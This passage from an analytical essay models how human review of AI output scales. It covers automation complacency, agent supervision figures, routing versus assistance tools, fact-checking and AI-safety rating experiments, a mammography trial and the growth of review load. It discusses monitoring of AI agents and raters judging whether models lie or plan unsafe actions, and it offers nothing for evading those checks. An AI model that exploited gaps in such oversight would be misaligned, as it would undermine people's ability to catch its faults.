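- Monitor the reviewing itself, with planted errors and with signs such as a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.
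- Have people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and teach them which errors to expect and how to notice that their own attention is slipping.
- Schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and divide long-running work into shifts.
- Choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from an approval, and drop output targets that discourage careful checking.

The paper tests none of these measures. Recording a verdict first may not be enough, since it did not keep Recchia's participants from deferring to the chatbot. Planted errors can also do harm. Bainbridge warned that if engineers made a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues worry more that managers could use the same records to judge staff performance.

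Practice without AI follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice during ordinary work.

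The practice takes time away from review. If the team in the running example spends 5% of its hours on unaided work, it reads 285 outputs a day instead of 300. To catch as many faults as before, its reviewers would have to recognise 84% of the faulty outputs instead of 80%. Even if the practice only keeps the detection rate at 80%, the team will catch more faults than it would without the practice, provided that the rate would otherwise have dropped below 76%. Ordinary records would not show this benefit, so a manager under pressure could easily cut the practice first.

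### How much time supervision takes

Anthropic's staff use agents far more than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the agents employees were directing interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The half-week figure measures review load, not time actually spent, and it leaves out the time needed to judge and correct the work.

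Employees turn to what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work instead of reading everything. Meta-work includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. According to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, it grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A share of sessions cannot be converted into hours, so it is unclear how much time supervision takes in total.

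Press accounts differ on another of the report's figures. BusinessToday reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, writes that waiting for people accounts for 80% of session delays, which could be much less time. Either way, the figure measures agents' waiting time rather than people's working time. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, which leaves less time to answer the agents.

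Formal monitoring takes very little human time by comparison. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's own figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. Software checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. People received about 50 high-priority cases a week, which would occupy two or three full-time reviewers at two hours per case. This is an extreme case of routing. The figures do not include how many harmful actions the software let through.

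Engineers also review code as part of their ordinary work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* reports that engineers there now each submit five times as many code changes as six months earlier. If they spent the same total time on review as before, each change would get a fifth as much time.

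### Why expert reviewers are scarcer

A company can hire more reviewers within months, though perhaps not fast enough to match the growth in volume. Training someone to recognise faults that other reviewers miss takes much longer. Specialists learn this largely by doing the work and having more experienced colleagues correct them, and an organisation most wants those same colleagues to review its AI's output.

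Hiring beginners adds to experts' workload before it relieves it, as the patent office's rules show. A senior examiner has to review a newcomer's decisions. To sign off decisions alone, examiners must pass two evaluation periods and usually spend several years in the upper grades. In artificial intelligence, an examiner at the lowest grade in the study also gets nearly twice as many hours per application as one at the highest, so the office expects about half as much work from the newcomer.

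AI may also reduce the number of people who start on this path. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that automating entry-level security work could remove the tasks through which newcomers learn. Newcomers might then be able to run powerful agents without understanding the systems well enough to notice the agents' mistakes. Bainbridge raised the same concern about later generations of operators, but for now the paper's claim is a prediction.

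The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, People Matters reports. Its managers also now put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise. The company was still hiring more technical people overall, and one employer can recruit experts trained elsewhere. But if most employers reduced their junior share in this way, fewer people would get the work experience that future experts need.

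## The two approaches under one review budget

The team in the running example has 1,800 minutes a day whichever approach it chooses, so r × d compares the two approaches directly. The table shows what share of the faults the team catches in that time with random reading, with a tool that halves reading time, with the router described earlier, and with the tool and router together.

| Approach | Outputs read | Reach | Detection rate | Share of faults caught |
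|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading | 300 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Tool, detection holds | 600 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Tool, reviewers rely on it too much | 600 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Router | 300 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Router and tool, detection holds | 600 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Router and tool, reviewers rely on it too much | 600 | 95% | 60% | 57% |

These inputs are illustrative. A weaker router or a better tool would reverse the ranking, so the break-even points are more useful.

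With the tool, the team reads 600 outputs at random. It catches more than it would without the tool only if

0.6 × d > 0.24

so the detection rate must stay above 40%. In other words, a tool that doubles the number of outputs read can cost reviewers up to half their detection rate before it does harm. For the router the condition is

r × 0.8 > 0.24

so reach must exceed 30%, which is what a random draw would give. The router only has to do better than chance, although one that ranks the producer's most confident mistakes last could do worse. To match the tool at its best, the router needs a reach of 60%.

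Once a router is in place, detection can fall much less before the tool does more harm than good. With the router alone, reviewers already catch 64% of faulty outputs, and reading twice as many outputs raises reach only from 80% to 95%, because few faulty outputs are left to add. Adding the tool helps only if 0.95 × d > 0.64, where d is the detection rate, so detection must stay above 67%. If it falls to 60%, the share caught drops from 64% to 57%, though the same tool would still help a team that reads outputs at random.

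The table leaves out two drawbacks. Reading 600 outputs instead of 300 raises the number of false alarms from about 15 a day to about 29. The router needs an audit sample, which takes up some of the team's readings. If the team uses 50 of its 300 readings on outputs drawn at random from those the router passed over, it still catches at least 55% of the faults, provided the router's highest-ranked outputs contain the most faults.

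### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Few studies test both approaches on the same work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did so at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini models had given to users. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

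The AI fact-checker matched the labels on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid raters who did their own research matched them 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority verdict of five or six people. The researchers then used the human verdicts only for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

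If we count the AI's wrong verdicts as faults, there were about 236 faults, and about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that people read. People saw 47% of the faults by reading 15% of the sentences. Reading every sentence would have raised reach to 100%, but the human majority verdicts would then have replaced all of the AI's, and accuracy would have been 80.6%.

The difference arises because the router sent people the sentences where they could improve on the AI's verdicts. On the 280 uncertain sentences, human verdicts are more accurate than deferring to the AI if people correct its wrong verdicts at more than about 1.5 times the rate at which they overturn its right ones. On the remaining 1,638, where the AI was right about 92% of the time, the first rate would have to be more than 12 times the second.

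Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to report the result, so it probably looks slightly better than it is. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

In the next round, separate groups of raters checked the uncertain sentences, each seeing different parts of the AI's output. Those who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. They did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A one-round debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

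Showing raters the search results and quoted passages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that improved their overall accuracy on these sentences. With this help, raters were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

Routing therefore affects which help is suitable. A router sends people the cases the AI is least sure about. If the same AI also advises them, its advice is at its worst on those cases. In this experiment, the adviser was wrong on about 40% of the sentences that people saw, compared with 12% of all sentences. A team that tests an assistant on ordinary outputs and then uses it on routed cases could badly overestimate how much it helps.

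Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with routing and evidence together, two points higher than with routing alone. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the first round and the assisted ratings came from a later one that was open to people who had already taken part. In a final round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and overall accuracy with routing alone was 90.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to keep adapting the assistance it gives raters as they improve.

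### A harder test

This success has since been hard to repeat on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items, so even a router that always chose correctly between them could have gained at most 8.9 points.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for tasks with more to gain from dividing questions between people and a model. They assembled 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying, from eight datasets on which both people and models make many mistakes. The majority answer of three paid raters was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3%. The raters' majority was right and the model wrong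 on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect router between the two would have scored 78.0%.

No real router came close on average. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, each with several routing rules. Even when they used the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The models' confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepMind's router had an easier job because it handled a single kind of task and based each sentence's confidence score on 50 runs.

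The researchers also gave raters two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, a Gemini model divided the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, reaching 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided questions.

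This may be because raters moved towards the model's answer whether or not it was right, as people did in Recchia's experiments. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the lying questions. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying what it lacked.

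To break even, a tool that doubles the number of outputs read must preserve half the former detection rate under random reading and 84% of it behind the router (67% instead of 80%). On the questions the models got wrong, raters kept 56% and 60% of their former accuracy, which is enough under random reading but not behind the router. On detailed unsafe plans for agents, raters kept more than 90% of their detection rate, recognising 89.7% of the plans without help and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

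That comparison assumes the help also halves reading time, which the accuracy figures don't measure. Shi and colleagues treat the differences between assisted and unassisted raters as observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their questions were also unusually hard for the models, so people had more opportunity to correct the models than they would in most ordinary work.

Routing did not make up for the harm done by the help. Shi and colleagues compared each rater's answer with the model's and kept the more confident one. Raters who had worked through questions that Gemini had divided into parts reported higher confidence, so the router chose their answers more often. The combined result was half a point less accurate than with unassisted raters, although the 95% range runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.6.

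### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of both approaches together comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...*, describe how the AI-supported arm worked:

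1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The software hid these marks at first, and the radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of a reading.
4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for further tests, after a consensus meeting in difficult cases.

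The AI thus allocated second readings, a load-side measure, and pointed out possible cancers, a capacity-side measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screening that did not detect them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each arm.

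| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the number of false alarms was almost the same. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings with AI support and 2.4 without it. The trial didn't measure reading time, and each reading may have taken a little longer when the radiologist also had to consider the AI's marks.

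At least one radiologist read every examination in both arms, so reach was one and the last row of the table is also the detection rate. Removing second readings cannot by itself reveal more cancers, so the allocation saved work, while the marks and risk scores probably raised detection. Radiologists could see the score before they started, and Hernström and colleagues hoped this would make them more alert when cancer was more likely, countering the tendency to miss rare targets. No group of women had only the allocation or only the marks and scores, so we cannot tell from the trial how much each contributed.

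The evidence is weaker on later cancers than on detection. The fall from 93 to 82 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the 95% confidence interval, from 35% lower to 18% higher, just meets that standard. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI support, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Radiologists did not find more of the low-grade early cancers that raise the most concern about unnecessary treatment.

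The radiologists called back only 39% of the women the AI placed in the highest-risk 1%, although their instructions were to call back all of them except obvious false positives. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, so they had good grounds for overruling the AI.

Reviewing generated work differs from reading mammograms in ways that matter for this result. The AI looked for tumours in images it had not produced, whereas a model that scores generated work may share the misunderstanding that caused a fault. Mammogram readers also look for the same disease in the same part of the body every time, so developers can calibrate a score on many past cases. Pathology results and the cancer registry later show who was right, whereas nobody may ever discover a missed fault in a legal draft.

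The starting point also differed, because Swedish screening already gave each examination two readings. The AI could therefore remove tens of thousands of readings without leaving any examination unread. A team that reads 30% of its outputs has no second readings to remove.

Seeing a suspicious spot is also a different task from following an argument. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates perceptual tasks, in which the system flags something in an image, from open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor must combine scattered information into a diagnosis. Among the perceptual tasks, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. A radiologist can judge a marked area by looking at it, but a reviewer warned about a design decision in a large program may need an hour to find out whether the warning is right.

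### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

People who label a model's outputs for training face a similar choice, but their labels can change how the model behaves on outputs that nobody reads, whereas a reviewer who catches a fault in ordinary use prevents only that fault. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Shlegeris called for research on how the balance between the number and quality of labels shifts as models grow. Later that year, Mallen and Belrose examined the choice between many cheap labels and a few good ones in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024).

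A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose 60 hours of human time buy either 600 six-minute labels or 60 one-hour labels, and each label is simply "good" or "bad". If a label is right with probability q and the mistakes are random, then n labels teach a model about as much as

n × (2q − 1)²

perfect ones. The approximation holds when each label carries only a little information about the pattern the model has to learn. If the quick labels are right 75% of the time, 600 of them are worth 600 × 0.25 = 150 perfect labels. If the slow ones are right 95% of the time, 60 of them are worth about 49. The cheap labels win easily. But if the quick labels are right only 60% of the time, they are worth 24, and the slow ones win. The break-even accuracy is about 64%.

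The calculation assumes random mistakes, so it fails when labellers all make the same mistake. If people under time pressure tend to approve clean-looking code with a subtle security hole, training on ten times as many of their labels will make the model more likely to write such code. Shared mistakes become more likely as outputs get harder to judge, which is an argument for spending more of the budget on each label even where the calculation favours collecting more labels.

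The DeepMind experiments give newer evidence, but they measure how accurately people label each sentence, not what a model learns from the labels. The majority verdict of five or six inexperienced raters was right 80.6% of the time in the first round, while a single practised rater working without AI was right 82.7% of the time in the last. At the average pace of each round, the group spent about 13 minutes on a sentence and the practised rater under five. The practised rater's time is uncertain because the last round's average includes raters who had AI help, and neither time includes the hours raters spent practising. Still, a smaller group of regular raters may well be the better choice for a team that expects to need labels for months.

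### When the load keeps growing

All these comparisons take one day's load as given. Naito argues that if the load keeps growing, measures that only add capacity must eventually fail. Suppose the review load starts at W₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, while capacity starts at C₀ and grows each year by a fixed amount, a × C₀. After t years they are

load = W₀ × (1 + g)^t

capacity = C₀ × (1 + a × t)

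Let s = C₀ / W₀ be the initial slack, with s greater than one, so that reviewers can do the whole job at first. Load catches up with capacity when

(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

The left side grows by a constant factor each year while the right side grows by a constant amount, so the left side eventually overtakes for any positive g. If load grows 30% a year, a team that starts with twice the capacity it needs (s = 2) and never hires runs out of capacity after 2.6 years. If the team adds 10% of its original capacity every year, it lasts 3.9 years.

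When capacity does not grow, multiplying it by k postpones the overload by ln k / ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth, doubling capacity therefore buys

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

A permanent 95% cut in load has the same effect as multiplying capacity by 20, and buys

ln 20 / ln 1.3 ≈ 11.4 years

The 95% cut is a load-side measure, and it too only delays the problem. Naito's argument therefore favours load-side measures that slow growth, rather than load-side measures in general. Lowering growth from 30% to 15% a year would nearly double the time left, however long that is. A binding limit on the number of submissions stops growth in V, leaving only growth in L.

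The running example is already past Naito's limit, since its load is more than three times its capacity. After five years of 30% growth, it would have about 3,700 outputs a day, 74 of them faulty. A team that still read 300 at random would catch 6.5% of the faults, and a team with the time-saving tool would catch 13%. A router could still catch the same share as before, because the 300 outputs it selects for review have room for all 74 faulty ones, but it would have to pick them out from many more sound ones. Even if it still caught 64%, the number of faulty outputs that escape would rise from about 7 a day to about 27.

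### What the growth argument assumes

The conclusion depends on capacity growing by a fixed amount. Naito also works out what happens if capacity compounds at a rate h:

- If h is lower than g, load still overtakes capacity, but later. With s = 2 and 30% load growth, it takes 8.7 years when capacity grows by 20% a year and 17.7 years when it grows by 25%.
- If h equals or exceeds g, load never overtakes capacity.

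Naito thinks review capacity that depends on trained people is unlikely to compound, because an institution would need 30% more reviewers every year. He assumes that AI assistance will speed up reviewers only once, by a limited factor. If the assistance keeps improving, capacity could compound without any hiring, and his argument would fail. The proof cannot show whether future tools will improve this way.

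To offset 30% annual growth in volume, the tools would have to cut the time per check by 23% every year. A six-minute check would take 1.6 minutes after five years and 26 seconds after ten, and reviewers would still have to recognise 80% of the faults. That seems hard to achieve if a person has to understand each output. It would be easier if machines could settle a growing share of the questions by themselves, as Lean does for proofs. Naito excludes work that machines can verify and accepts that his argument would lose its force if such work became a growing share of the total.

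The existing studies give little support to either view. In the DeepMind experiments, the form of help that had worked best stopped making a difference as raters improved, which is the opposite of compounding. But the experiments covered one assistant over a few rounds, so they do not show how much a better assistant would add.

The growth of the load is uncertain too. Naito cites evidence that authors who adopted language models increased their output by between 24% and 89%, but these are one-time jumps. Spreading them over the years in which authors adopt the tools gives growth of 10% to 27% a year, which he considers plausible but not established. Some fields are already growing faster. For example, mathematics submissions to arXiv from January to August 2026 were 33.5% above the same months of 2025. Growth could also slow once most authors have adopted the tools, and if it stopped before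 the load reached capacity, there would be no overload.

The argument also applies only where outsiders decide how much work arrives for review, as at patent offices and journals. A company that runs its own agents can tell them to produce less. The software company whose pull requests tripled had been trying to double them.

Naito also simulated Flow-by-Flow, his combination of submission limits and a load score. Across 100,000 random draws of the parameters, the full design outlasted extra supervision alone in 91% of cases, by a median of three years. He assumed the parameter ranges rather than estimating them from data. Nobody has used the score, so there is no evidence for two of the most influential inputs, how much load it removes at first and how long submitters take to get round it. If the score's effect fades within about six years, the design outlasts extra supervision in fewer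 than half of the draws.

Limiting submissions works better than extra supervision alone. If time per submission does not grow, the limit keeps load within capacity for the full 30 years of the simulation, while extra supervision alone fails in 94.5% of draws. If volume and time per submission both grow, the limit still never does worse than extra supervision alone, as long as running it takes no resources away from reviewers.

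Review capacity grows by a fixed amount under every strategy in the simulation, so the simulation cannot show what would happen if the gains from AI assistance compounded. An organisation could start to find out by using its own records to track how fast its review load grows and how fast the time per check falls. It would also need to plant faults regularly to test whether reviewers still catch them, because shorter checks could look like growing capacity even if reviewers were missing more.
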